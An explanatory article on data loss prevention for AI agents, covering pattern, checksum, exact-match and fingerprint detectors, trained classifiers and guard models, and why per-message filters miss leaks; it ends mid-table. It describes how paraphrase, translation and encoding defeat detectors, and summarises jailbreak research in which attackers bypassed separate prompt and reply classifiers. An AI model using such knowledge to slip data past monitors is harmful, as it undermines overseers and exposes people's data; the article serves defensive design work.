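# Data loss prevention for AI agents: why filters that judge one message at a time miss leaks, and what stateful designs add

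## What data loss prevention does, and what changes when an agent moves the data

Data loss prevention (DLP) is the use of software and rules to detect sensitive data and to stop or report its unauthorised disclosure. The data might be credit card numbers, health records, passwords, source code or a list of clients. The *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines data loss as the exposure of proprietary, sensitive or classified information through theft or leakage. The owner usually still has the data but no longer controls who else has it. An employee who steals a client list causes data loss, and so does one who attaches the wrong spreadsheet to an email.

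Organisations adopted DLP to police their own staff's traffic. In the early 2000s, data could leave by only a few routes, such as email and USB drives, according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*. By the end of that decade, a typical enterprise had millions of emails going in and out and thousands of file transfers every day, according to *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010).

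An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can open files, query databases and send messages as well as write text. It may read a customer's record in one step, summarize it in the next and send the summary several steps later. Most DLP systems, and most of the content filters that companies place around AI models, judge one message at a time, and each of these steps can look harmless on its own.

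### Where DLP inspects data, and how it responds

Security staff classify data by what is happening to it, and IBM's *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?* gives the usual definitions. Data at rest is in storage, such as on a hard disk or in a cloud archive. Data in use is being read, processed, updated or deleted by a person or program. Data in motion is travelling through a network or a messaging app, and IBM considers it the least secure of the three. Each state needs different tools. A scanner can search file shares for data at rest, a program on a laptop can refuse to copy a document to a USB stick, and a gateway can examine outgoing mail.

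Egress is the movement of data out of the environment an organisation is protecting. Most cases that matter for agents involve data in motion on its way out, though the agent has usually already taken the data from storage and worked on it.

When a DLP system finds something, it can log the event, warn the user, redact the sensitive part and let the rest through, or block the whole transfer. Purview, Microsoft's suite of data-protection tools, logs all monitored activity by default. It can also show a pop-up warning, block a transfer but let the user override the block by giving a reason, or block it outright. In Teams, Microsoft's chat program, it can hide sensitive information, and it can move a stored file into quarantine. The milder options exist because blocking disrupts work, and Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* states that the aim is to keep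 staff compliant without needlessly interrupting them.

### One email, from interception to verdict

Suppose a payroll clerk is about to email an outside accountant a spreadsheet containing 95 US social security numbers. Microsoft gives almost the same case as an example of a DLP condition.

Before the clerk does anything, an administrator has written a policy rule that pairs conditions (the item contains social security numbers and the recipient is outside the organisation) with an action. Purview stores the policy centrally and copies it to Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, and from there to Outlook on the clerk's computer.

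The clerk may first notice the rule while still writing the email. Samuel Merritt University's help page for staff and students, *Microsoft DLP Emailing of Sensitive Data*, describes a notice above the email that names the type of sensitive information and explains why the message cannot be sent immediately. A sender who thinks the software is wrong can report the mistake from the same notice.

When the clerk presses "send", the system intercepts the message and passes its text and attachment to one or more detectors. A detector is any component that inspects content and returns a match, a score or a verdict. It may be a pattern, a fingerprint of a known document or a trained model. A pattern is the natural way to detect a social security number, and Purview can also validate the candidate number with an internal function and look for supporting evidence nearby, such as the words "social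 security". Purview also uses machine learning for content that is hard to describe with a pattern.

The rule then combines the detectors' findings with the details of the transfer. Here the count is 95 and the recipient is external, so both conditions hold and Purview takes the specified action, such as a block that the clerk can override. It records the event in the audit log and, if the administrator has turned on alerts, posts one to a dashboard for an analyst to investigate.

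The accountant may be entitled to the spreadsheet, in which case the block disrupts ordinary business even though the detector was correct about the numbers. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to run a new policy in simulation mode first, which records matches without acting on them, and to tune the conditions before turning the policy on.

### How often DLP blocks the loss

The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era*, released in October 2026, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among respondents who had experienced data loss, 16% said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left the organisation. IT Brew reports that in just over a third of incidents, detection came after the data had left.

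The alliance ran the survey with Jazz, which sells an AI-based DLP product and advertises it as the replacement for rule-based tools, so Jazz benefits if existing DLP looks bad. The 16% figure is also based only on respondents that had suffered a loss, which might exclude organisations whose DLP stopped every attempt. It therefore doesn't measure how often DLP stops an attempted leak.

The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of judging messages one at a time. It covers DLP programmes in general, and a programme can fail because nobody was watching the channel or because the administrator had set the rule to log only. The alliance itself cites false positives and pressure from the business as limits on enforcement. Its results on generative AI suggest a coverage problem. Respondents named generative AI tools as an exfiltration risk more often than any other route, but only 29% could routinely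 produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to those tools.

### The agent loop and its inspection points

The payroll email follows a sequence that DLP designers could once assume, in which a person opens a file and sends it to somebody. Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that data no longer moves this way because agents now connect to data sources directly.

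An agent works in a loop. A program around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: standing instructions, the user's message and whatever has happened so far. The model reads the context and produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to read data or to act. The program carries out each tool call and adds the result to the context for the model to read next. This repeats until the model writes a final reply.

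Suppose a broadband customer asks the support chat on the company's website why their August bill is higher than July's. The agent looks up a help article, fetches the customer's billing record from an internal database and answers. A detector could inspect the data at any of six points in this process.

| Inspection point | What passes there in the billing task | What is missing from that content alone |
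|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's question and account number | The company's data, since the agent has fetched none yet |
| Retrieved document | A help article about a price rise in August | Who will receive text based on the article |
| Tool arguments | A request for the billing record of one account | The record, and any proof that the account belongs to the person in the chat |
| Tool result | Name, address, plan, payments, and a staff note calling the customer a credit risk | Where the agent will send any of it |
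| Final reply | Two paragraphs explaining the increase | The record from which the model drew them |
| Network request | Traffic carrying the reply to the customer's browser | The steps that produced the reply |

The email model of DLP fits the fourth row worst. The tool result is full of personal data, and a strict filter would block it. But the agent needs the record to answer the question, and the customer is entitled to most of what is in it. If the filter lets the record through, checks at later points have to catch any leak with less evidence. Suppose the reply mentions that the company doubts the customer's ability to pay. That sentence discloses the staff note, even though it contains no account number and matches no document. A detector can identify the disclosure only by comparing the reply with the record.

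An agent that answers a question normally writes new text. People paraphrase too, but a person who leaks a file often sends the file itself.

In the last row, if the company rents its model from an outside provider, each pass through the loop sends the context, including the staff note, to that provider. Egress then begins with the first call to the model, before the customer reads anything. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the contract between the two firms, so a detector can't determine it from the traffic alone.

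Deployed products already raise alerts in both directions. Netskope, a security vendor, calls a violation "upstream" when a user or agent sends sensitive information to an AI application, and "downstream" when an AI service returns information that the recipient is not authorised to see. Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double* cites Netskope's 2026 report, in which 8,752 of every 10,000 AI alerts were upstream and 924 were downstream. Over a year, downstream cases rose from an average of 12 a week per organisation to 31. The report attributes the rise to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data sources and tools, and found that transactions over it grew by 375% in ten weeks. These figures come from a single vendor, combine alerts for employees and agents, and exclude leaks that triggered no alert.

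A turn is one user input together with the model's response to it, and it may contain many tool calls. The turn in the billing task contained two. If the customer then asks for a refund, that begins a second turn in the same session. A session is the set of turns and tool calls that the system treats as one piece of work. The trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent read, wrote and did in the session, and every row of the table is a fragment of a trajectory.

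### Stateless and stateful decisions

A stateless decision depends only on the message being inspected, so the same message gets the same verdict whatever came before it. A stateful decision also depends on a stored record of earlier messages, actions or data accesses.

The payroll rule is stateless because it only counts the social security numbers inside one email. A limit of 95 numbers per sender per day would be stateful, because the system would have to keep a running tally across emails. In the billing task, "Never send a full card number to a customer" is also stateless. "Once the agent has opened a staff note, a person must review what it sends" is stateful, because the system has to remember whether the agent has opened a note. That takes only one yes-or-no entry per session, but the system cannot apply the rule without it.

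Long before AI agents, security agencies called one version of this problem data aggregation. NIST's glossary defines it as compiling individual pieces of data that together could warrant a higher classification than the separate pieces, or could help an adversary. A filter that examines each piece separately can correctly judge every one harmless and still miss that the combination is sensitive.

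A system can store data, check the recipient and log traffic while still making stateless decisions. Stored fingerprints of confidential documents, even a million of them, are part of the rule as long as the traffic doesn't alter them. The recipient's address is part of the message because it travels with the email. A log doesn't affect a decision if the system doesn't read it before deciding. Purview can group alerts by rule over a window of time, and by user in a preview feature. This helps an analyst notice a pattern afterwards, but it doesn't by itself change the verdict on the next email.

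With language models, the word "message" is ambiguous because the program around the model may resend the whole conversation at every step. A detector that receives only the newest reply makes a stateless decision. If it receives the full transcript, its verdict can depend on a record the agent opened twenty steps earlier, so the decision is stateful even though the detector retains nothing between calls. However, the detector can't take earlier accesses into account if they are missing from the transcript, which happens when the program trims old material to save space or the customer starts a new session the next day.

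## How patterns and fingerprints judge a message

Before the payroll rule can count social security numbers, a detector has to tell them apart from other nine-digit numbers in the spreadsheet. DLP products do much of this detection without a trained model, using patterns for data in a fixed format, hashed lists for values the organisation already has on file, and fingerprints for documents. These methods always give the same result for the same text and stored data, so an administrator can often work out by hand why a message matched.

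### Patterns, checksums and nearby keywords

A pattern detector usually starts with a regular expression, which describes a string of characters, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. It runs quickly, but it matches anything with the right shape. People often write social security numbers without hyphens, and *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis* lists bank account numbers, phone numbers and taxpayer identification numbers as commonly confused with them. Weaver, Shen and Johnson wrote it for Cloudflare, a network and security company that sells a DLP product.

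Payment card numbers allow a second test. The issuer calculates the last digit from the others using the Luhn formula, so that a computer can catch typing mistakes. To check a number, a program moves from right to left and doubles every second digit, starting with the second-to-last. It subtracts 9 from any result above 9, then adds up all the digits. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

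Take 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that developers use to test payment systems. The program doubles eight of its digits: the 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s, which add 14. The other eight 1s add 8. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number is valid. (Purview has an exception for reserved test numbers, so passing the check doesn't guarantee a match there.)

The Luhn check catches any typing mistake that changes a single digit, but it is much weaker at separating card numbers from other long numbers. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits brings the total to a multiple of 10, so about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes. If a retailer emails its warehouse a list of 5,000 random 16-digit order numbers, a detector that checks only length and checksum will flag about 500 of them as card numbers.

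Products can reduce this by also checking the leading digits, since each card network uses its own ranges. That helps little if the retailer's order numbers all start with a 4, as Visa's card numbers do. The lenient setting in Cisco Umbrella's *Credit Card Number* combines a list of accepted formats with the Luhn check and doesn't require specific text nearby. Cisco makes the strict setting the default.

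Detectors usually reduce chance matches by requiring corroborating text. Microsoft calls Purview's pattern-based detectors "sensitive information types". According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, each one has a primary element, such as the number itself, and may have supporting elements, such as a keyword or a date, that must appear within a set number of characters of it. Microsoft's example requires a name, an account number or a date of birth within 250 characters of a social security number. The supporting element must fit entirely inside that window, so if the window ends halfway through a name, the name doesn't count and the detector reports no match.

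Microsoft's *Credit card number* (2024) describes a rule that looks for 14 to 19 digits passing the Luhn check. A high-confidence match also needs a keyword or an expiry date within 300 characters, while a low-confidence match needs neither. If the warehouse email contains only order numbers, requiring high confidence removes all 500 false matches.

But the keyword list is broad. It includes "reference number" and "transaction number". If the retailer's software prints "Reference number" beside each order, the false matches can return with high confidence. The list also includes "Visa", which could cause the same problem for a travel agency that writes about travel visas.

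A keyword requirement also causes misses. Weaver and colleagues note that keyword lists are incomplete and people misspell words. Many genuine social security numbers appear beside a name with no identifying keyword. In a long table exported as plain text, the heading "Card number" may be thousands of characters above the last row. An administrator can copy Purview's built-in type and widen the window to the whole document, which Microsoft suggests as a fix for missed matches, but then one mention of "credit card" on page 1 can support a chance match on page 40.

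A pattern detector stores only the rule and its keyword lists, not the organisation's customer data, so it can flag a number as a possible card number but can't identify whose card it is.

### Confidence levels and counts

Purview rates the evidence for each match as low (65), medium (75) or high (85) confidence. A rule set to low confidence accepts matches at all three levels, so it misses the least and raises the most false alarms. A rule set to high accepts only high-confidence matches, so it misses more.

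The administrator then chooses how many matches an item must contain before the rule applies. Microsoft recommends around five to ten for high-confidence patterns and 20 or more for low-confidence ones. The higher count presumably helps because one 16-digit number without supporting evidence may well be a coincidence, whereas 20 in the same file look more like a list of cards. But a file with many numbers of the same kind can also contain many coincidental matches. In a list of 200 random order numbers, about 20 will pass the Luhn check, which is enough to meet the higher threshold.

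The number of matches also determines how severe the response is. By default, several of Microsoft Purview's ready-made financial policies send a notification when someone shares one to nine card numbers with an outsider. For 10 to 500, they block the sharing but let the user override the block, and they also send an incident report. Other products offer similar choices, such as Check Point's *DLP Policy Sensitivity Level*, which has five presets, from more than 0 matches to more than 20.

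These thresholds are reasonable because exposing 300 customers does more harm than exposing three. But like the payroll rule, they apply to one item at a time, so they can't detect a leak spread over many messages.

A count can also be too low within a single file, because the detector can only count matches in text the system has extracted. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* gives a limit of 2 MB of extracted text per file. Administrators can write a separate rule for incomplete scans, so that a very large attachment doesn't pass just because the scan ended early.

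### What "context" means

DLP vendors usually use "context" to mean the text around a match, such as the 300 characters in Purview's card rule. Microsoft's *Define what the policy detects* also uses "context-based" for signals about the transfer itself, which are the action, the destination and the user. Neither meaning covers what an agent read earlier in the session.

When someone pastes text into a web form in a supported browser, Purview evaluates the text independently of how the organisation had classified the source file, according to the policy reference. If a paragraph pasted from a confidential file contains no recognisable pattern, this check can't use the file's classification to flag it.

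In April 2025, Cloudflare made "AI context analysis" available as an account-level setting. It adds a form of memory and addresses the main weakness of keyword lists, that somebody has to write them. Weaver and colleagues describe a system that instead learns from corrections made by each customer's administrators.

After an ordinary pattern matches, Cloudflare removes the matched text and passes the words around it to a language model, which converts them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings even if the wording differs. The system then searches the customer's earlier matches for the most similar passages. It lowers its confidence in the new match if administrators marked those earlier matches as false positives, and raises it if they marked them as correct.

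In the warehouse example, an administrator might mark the first few order numbers as false positives. A later email about another shipment would get a lower confidence score, even if it never used the word "order". But because Cloudflare removes the number before making the comparison, the system will also lower its confidence in a match when a real customer card number later appears in an email about a shipment.

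Cloudflare tested the feature on its own employees' traffic and reports a significant reduction in false positives, but Weaver and colleagues give no rate. They report that a pattern match typically delays a request by about 400 milliseconds, and in rare cases by 1.5 seconds, while requests with no match aren't delayed. When it launched as a closed beta, the feature worked only in English and only on web traffic. Customers couldn't see how their past reports had affected a decision.

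This makes the decision stateful, because an administrator's correction can change the verdict on a later, identical email. But the system stores only groups of similar passages, with counts of how often they matched and what administrators reported. It deletes embeddings that it hasn't used for 60 days. The record doesn't link a message to the files that the same agent opened earlier in the session.

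Purview rules can also use another kind of history, a user's insider-risk level (minor, moderate or elevated), which a related Microsoft product assesses from the user's behaviour. This level can change the verdict on the next message, but it doesn't record which data the user or an agent has just read.

### Exact data matching

A pattern can show only that a number has the right form. Exact data matching checks whether the number belongs to one of the organisation's customers, patients or employees.

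The organisation exports a table of sensitive values, with one row per person and columns such as social security number, name and date of birth. It then hashes each value, turning it into a string of characters that is always the same for the same input and is hard to reverse. Microsoft's upload tool also mixes in a salt, a random value that prevents an attacker from looking up the hashes in a ready-made table.

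The DLP service receives and stores only the hashes. For extra protection, Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table for exact data match* recommends hashing the data on an isolated computer and copying the result to a second machine for upload. Cloudflare hashes the data in the administrator's browser, according to its *DLP Exact Data Match beta now available*.

Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* uses a fictional Isaiah Langer, whose social security number is 987-65-4320, to explain how Purview checks a message. An ordinary pattern detector first picks out the number as a candidate, and Purview hashes it. If the hash is in the stored table, Purview searches the surrounding text for the other values in the record, such as "Isaiah", "Langer" and his date of birth, separately and in combination. For fields of several words,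 such as a street address, it can hash consecutive words in the message and compare those hashes with the stored ones.

Exact matching misses any number that the pattern misses, because Purview compares only the numbers the pattern picks out with the table. The table, which can hold up to 100 million rows, also needs regular updates. An organisation can upload a new version up to five times a day, but a customer who joined after the latest upload isn't in the table.

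This nearly eliminates chance matches for card numbers. There are 10 quadrillion possible 16-digit numbers. If the retailer has stored a million card numbers, the chance that any of its 5,000 random order numbers matches a stored card is about one in two million.

Shorter numbers don't give the same protection. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so a table of one million social security numbers covers one in every thousand, and 5,000 random nine-digit numbers would produce about five false matches. A table at the 100-million-row limit would cover one in ten and produce about 500 false matches, as many as would pass the Luhn check. Matching the name and date of birth as well therefore matters a great deal with a large table, because a random number is unlikely to appear beside the right person's details.

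Microsoft suggests using both methods in one policy. The exact match can trigger a response after only a few matches because each is strong evidence. The ordinary pattern covers larger numbers of matches, including values missing from the table.

As with the payroll spreadsheet, a correct match doesn't mean the transfer is wrong. The hash of a customer's account number matches whether the agent sends the number to that customer or to a stranger.

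### Document fingerprinting

A merger plan or a product design may contain no identifying numbers. To catch these documents, DLP products can compare the text of a message with a stored fingerprint of the protected document.

One way to fingerprint a text is to break it into overlapping sequences of words. With three-word sequences, "the buyer will pay in cash" gives "the buyer will", "buyer will pay", "will pay in" and "pay in cash". The detector stores a hash of each sequence, then hashes every new message the same way and counts the hashes that match stored ones.

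To turn this count into a percentage, the designer has to choose what to divide it by. Let S(A) be the set of different word sequences in text A. The containment of A in another text B is:

C(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| ÷ |S(A)|

The numerator counts the sequences that appear in both texts, and the denominator counts all the sequences in A. The result is the fraction of A's sequences that also appear in B, so swapping the two texts usually changes it.

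Suppose someone copies a 300-word paragraph from a confidential 5,000-word document into an email and adds 20 words of their own. A text of n words contains n − 4 five-word sequences, so the document has 4,996, the email has 316 and the copied paragraph has 296. Assume that no sequence repeats within either text and that the 20 new words create no accidental matches.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
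|---|---|---|
| Share of the email that comes from the document | 296 ÷ 316 | 94% |
| Share of the document that appears in the email | 296 ÷ 4,996 | 6% |

Microsoft lets administrators set Purview's threshold for partial matches anywhere from 30% to 90%. This leak scores above 90% if Purview measures how much of the email matches the document, but far below 30% if it measures how much of the document appears in the email.

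Neither the document's length nor the message's length is the right denominator in every case. If someone pastes the entire document into a 50,000-word report, it makes up only about 10% of the report, so dividing by the message's length would miss the leak. A detector could calculate both shares and flag a message if either is high, but it would then also flag a two-line email that quotes a standard clause from a protected contract, because close to 100% of the email would match.

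Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether Purview measures a match as a share of the message or of the protected document. It describes the threshold as how much of the text in the scanned file must match the fingerprint, which suggests the message. But it also says that fingerprinting won't detect a file unless the file contains all the text of the original form, which suggests the protected document.

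The second reading fits the feature's main purpose, which is matching templates. In Microsoft's design, a company uploads a blank patent form, and Purview looks for completed copies. If an employee adds 800 words to a 200-word form, the template makes up at most about a fifth of the completed file. If the percentage were measured against the whole file, that copy would fall below the 30% minimum.

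Other vendors' descriptions also leave some doubt about what the match percentage measures. Skyhigh Security's *IDM (Enhanced) Fingerprint Match Criteria* describes a policy that looks for an entire document or a percentage of its content, which implies that the percentage is a share of the protected document. In *New detection entry type* (2025), Cloudflare describes a minimum similarity setting from 0 to 100% and says it will identify snippets as well as similar documents. If Cloudflare divides by the length of the protected document, a one-paragraph snippet would match only at a very low setting. An administrator who wants to detect copied paragraphs should test the product with a copied paragraph rather than rely on the percentage.

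Purview also offers exact matching, which requires identical text. Microsoft warns in *Apply document fingerprinting for templates* that converting a file to PDF or adding a header can prevent a 100% match, and it recommends a high threshold for partial matching for most documents.

An organisation can also store only about 100 fingerprints in Purview, and each template must contain between 256 and 204,800 characters. Microsoft therefore advises fingerprinting a small number of high-value documents. A memo that an agent finds in a shared folder probably has no fingerprint to compare with the agent's summary.

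### Paraphrase, translation and encoding

All these detectors need some part of the original text to survive until inspection. An agent that summarizes a file or answers in another language can remove that part without trying to evade the filter. The table below lists the effects on each detector that follow from how it works.

| Detector | After a paraphrase | After a translation |
|---|---|---|
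| Pattern and checksum | The number still matches if the writer keeps it, but a nearby keyword may disappear | The number still matches, but the keyword list has to cover the new language |
| Exact data match | Stored values still match, but supporting details may move too far away | Numbers still match, while a name in another alphabet has a different hash |
| Document fingerprint | Each changed word breaks several sequences | Almost no sequences survive |
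| Cloudflare's context analysis | It tolerates new wording around a match, but a pattern must match first | It worked only in English at launch |

Rewording weakens fingerprints the most because they depend on the wording itself. Suppose a rewrite of the 300-word paragraph has an 80% chance of keeping each word in place, independently of the others. A five-word sequence survives only if all five words do, so its chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The share of the email that matches the document then drops from 94% to about 31%, barely above Purview's lowest threshold, although most of the words are the same. Real paraphrases change words in clusters, so the figure could be higher or lower.

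Exact matching and card patterns withstand rewording better because anyone conveying a number normally has to reproduce its digits. Microsoft's card-number detector recognises numbers with or without the usual formatting, but unusual separators between the digits can prevent a match. In that case, Microsoft advises administrators to add a pattern for the missing format and apply the Luhn check to its matches.

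Encoding represents the same information with different characters, as when a program compresses a file, encrypts it or saves a page as an image. The detectors all compare characters, so the system has to recover the original text before any of them can work. Cloudflare's product can extract text from images with optical character recognition, which Cloudflare's *DLP account-level settings* (2025) lists among the options that an administrator can apply to all detection profiles at once. Purview's fingerprinting doesn't work on password-protected files or files that contain only images. An administrator can instead write a rule to block or review files that the system couldn't scan.

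The system gives no such warning when a model paraphrases a document, because it can scan the new text. For content that people or software have rewritten or summarized, Microsoft says that adding conditions about the action, the destination or the user often works better than tightening the patterns. A company could, for example, require approval for everything an agent sends to an outside address. That would stop the leaked summary, but it would also delay every harmless one, because the rule does not depend on what the text contains.

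## How trained classifiers judge a message or a transcript

A content classifier is a trained model that assigns text to categories. It can often recognise by its meaning that a summary is about a merger or a patient's illness, even if the summary shares no phrase with the confidential file. It learns from examples that people or other models have labelled, so nobody has to write a pattern for it. But recognising medical information doesn't reveal whose file the agent read, or whether the recipient is the patient. Whether the classifier can work those out depends on what else the program gives it to read.

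### From a score to a verdict

The classifier first turns the text into a list of numbers, x, that represents its meaning. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number by a weight, w, which it learned in training, then adds up the results and a constant, b:

z = w · x + b

The total, called a logit, can be any number, so the classifier converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

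A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier would flag only the text with a logit of 2.

Some services leave the threshold to the customer. In June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released InvokeGuardrailChecks, a set of checks for agents. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, the safety filters for Amazon's model-hosting service. According to AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026), each check returns a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and never blocks anything itself. AWS's example program blocks a message that scores 0.8 or more for violence or another harmful category, sends one that scores at least 0.4 to a person for review, and logs the rest.

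A classifier's score measures severity when the check is for harmful content, but in a check for personal data it measures the model's confidence that the text contains a particular item, such as an email address. AWS's example program records any personal data detected with a confidence of at least 0.7 but lets the message through, so an administrator who copied it unchanged would log leaks without blocking them.

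Lowering the threshold catches more leaks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector flags. Even a small rate matters for agents because one session can involve many checks. AWS expects some sessions to run to 20 turns or more, with a check on both the input and the output of each turn. If each of the 40 checks in a 20-turn session has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, the checks will interrupt about 4% of harmless sessions of that length (1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039).

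### Language models as guards

A language model can also act as the classifier. The program gives this guard model a written policy and the content to judge, and the guard outputs the name of a category. Meta released an early example, Llama Guard, in 2023. In the billing task, the policy might forbid the agent from revealing staff opinions about a customer's credit. A guard that follows the policy could flag the sentence about the customer's ability to pay, which matched no pattern or fingerprint.

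Qwen3Guard, a more recent family of open guard models, comes in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, used the largest one and describes its output. The guard labels a prompt or a response as safe, unsafe or controversial and identifies the type of harm. For a response, it also records whether the model refused the request. A program extracts these labels from the guard's text with a regular expression. The "controversial" label lets the company decide how strictly to treat borderline cases.

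A guard's categories limit what it can find. AWS's content filter covers hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. The remark about the customer's ability to pay fits none of these, and it contains no email address or account number for the separate personal-data check to detect.

### One message

Model Armor, Google Cloud's filtering service, checks prompts and responses separately. For prompts, Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* tells developers to submit only the user's latest message, without the conversation history or the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). This suits a filter that looks for threats in what users type, because the filter has already checked the earlier messages, and resubmitting them could repeat a false positive on every later turn.

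Microsoft's Prompt Shields, part of Azure AI Content Safety, looks for attempts to take control of a model. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* describes a 2024 preview version in which each request contains a user prompt and a list of documents, with no field for earlier turns. The service returns true or false for the prompt and for each document. The document check can still help prevent leaks, because Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists hidden instructions to steal data among the attacks the check looks for. If the check finds such an instruction in a web page, the program that called the service can keep that page away from the agent.

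Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (August 2025) announced a beta version of prompt protection, designed specifically for DLP, that inspects what employees type into ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity on the web. It classifies each prompt by content (the information the employee supplies) and by intent (what the employee wants back). For example, a request for the nearest grocery store contains personal data if it includes the employee's home address. A request for Jane Doe's address and date of birth contains only her name, but the employee intends to obtain personal data.

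The intent category is useful when the AI tool can search the company's records, because the system can block a request before the tool retrieves anything. An administrator might allow such requests from the human resources team and block them for engineers.

Cloudflare runs several models in parallel. Presidio looks for personal data, Promptguard2 for attacks, and Llama3-70B for a wider range of topics. Cloudflare acknowledges that Llama sometimes fails to follow its instructions and that text inside a prompt can mislead it. If a model fails to return a usable answer, the system may use the categories of similar past prompts instead. As with Cloudflare's context analysis, those prompts needn't come from the same conversation.

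The system also extracts a conversation ID, which lets an investigator retrieve the logged prompts and replies from one conversation together. Cloudflare describes this as a tool for investigation and doesn't mention using it to classify the next prompt. If an employee reveals a client's plans over five prompts, the system judges each one separately. According to Cloudflare's *New DLP topic based detection entries for AI prompt protection*, logging is optional and stores prompts that trigger a policy match, so if none of the five does, an investigator may find no record of them.

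### A prompt with its response

If the broadband customer asks whether the company doubts their ability to pay and the agent replies, "Yes, it does," the reply discloses the staff note. A classifier can't recognise the disclosure unless it reads the question as well as the reply.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar problem when defending against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two classifiers, one that reads only the prompt and one that reads only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this design, in some cases by getting replies that made sense only when read with the prompt.

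An "exchange classifier" replaced the two classifiers. It reads the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, and can compare each batch with the earlier text.

Anthropic tested each design with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They looked for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

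| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the vulnerability rate, but the counts are small. Red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, with about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer. The time they needed is further evidence of an improvement. They found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the earlier design, after 27 hours on average, but only one against the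 exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

Reading the prompt and reply together increased compute use by half. Anthropic reduced it with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because the user gets a refusal only if the second also flags the exchange.

For the final system, Anthropic replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which applies the simple formula above to numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

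The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a logit of 1, its score is 0.73. If the second classifier gives the same question a logit of −3, the combined logit is −0.8 and the score falls to 0.31.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so this isn't strictly a false positive rate. But if almost all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%.

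In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073%, and the exchange classifier on its own refused less than the final system. They also contrast the final system's rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. The saving in computing is much larger. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the earlier design in the table added the same amount, the final system would add less than 1%.

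Anthropic trained these classifiers on weapons-related content, so the error rates don't carry over to personal data.

### A window of recent turns

A program can give a classifier more context by sending it recent messages, such as the last ten. The classifier could then relate the customer's question to the agent's reply even if a clarifying question came between them. But if the agent summarized a confidential file twelve messages ago, the program won't send the summary.

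Size limits can impose a window even if the developer didn't choose one. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 10,000 characters (roughly 1,600 words) for a prompt in Prompt Shields, plus another 10,000 shared among up to five documents. Microsoft sets the same default limit for its general text filter and advises developers to split longer texts. A 25,000-character transcript would need three calls, and the filter would judge a question in the first part separately from its answer in the third.

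Model Armor has a much higher limit. Since September 2025, it has skipped any text or file larger than 4 MB, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. The calling program therefore has to distinguish content that passed the check from content that the service skipped. Model Armor's response helps by reporting separately whether each filter ran and whether it found a match.

### The whole transcript

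Developers who use Bedrock's Converse interface send the conversation to the model with each call and can attach a guardrail to the call. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says the guardrail assesses all the user and assistant text in the call unless developers mark specific parts for checking. Bedrock doesn't store the content and uses it only to generate the response, according to AWS's *BedrockRuntime / Client / converse*.

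The service is therefore stateless, but its decision can be stateful, because the program may send the customer's first question again with the tenth.

Azure AI Content Safety stores data to operate and to monitor for misuse, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety*. But a request to its Prompt Shields feature contains earlier turns only if the developer puts them in the prompt.

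| Service | What one call contains | What persists | Whether earlier turns can affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
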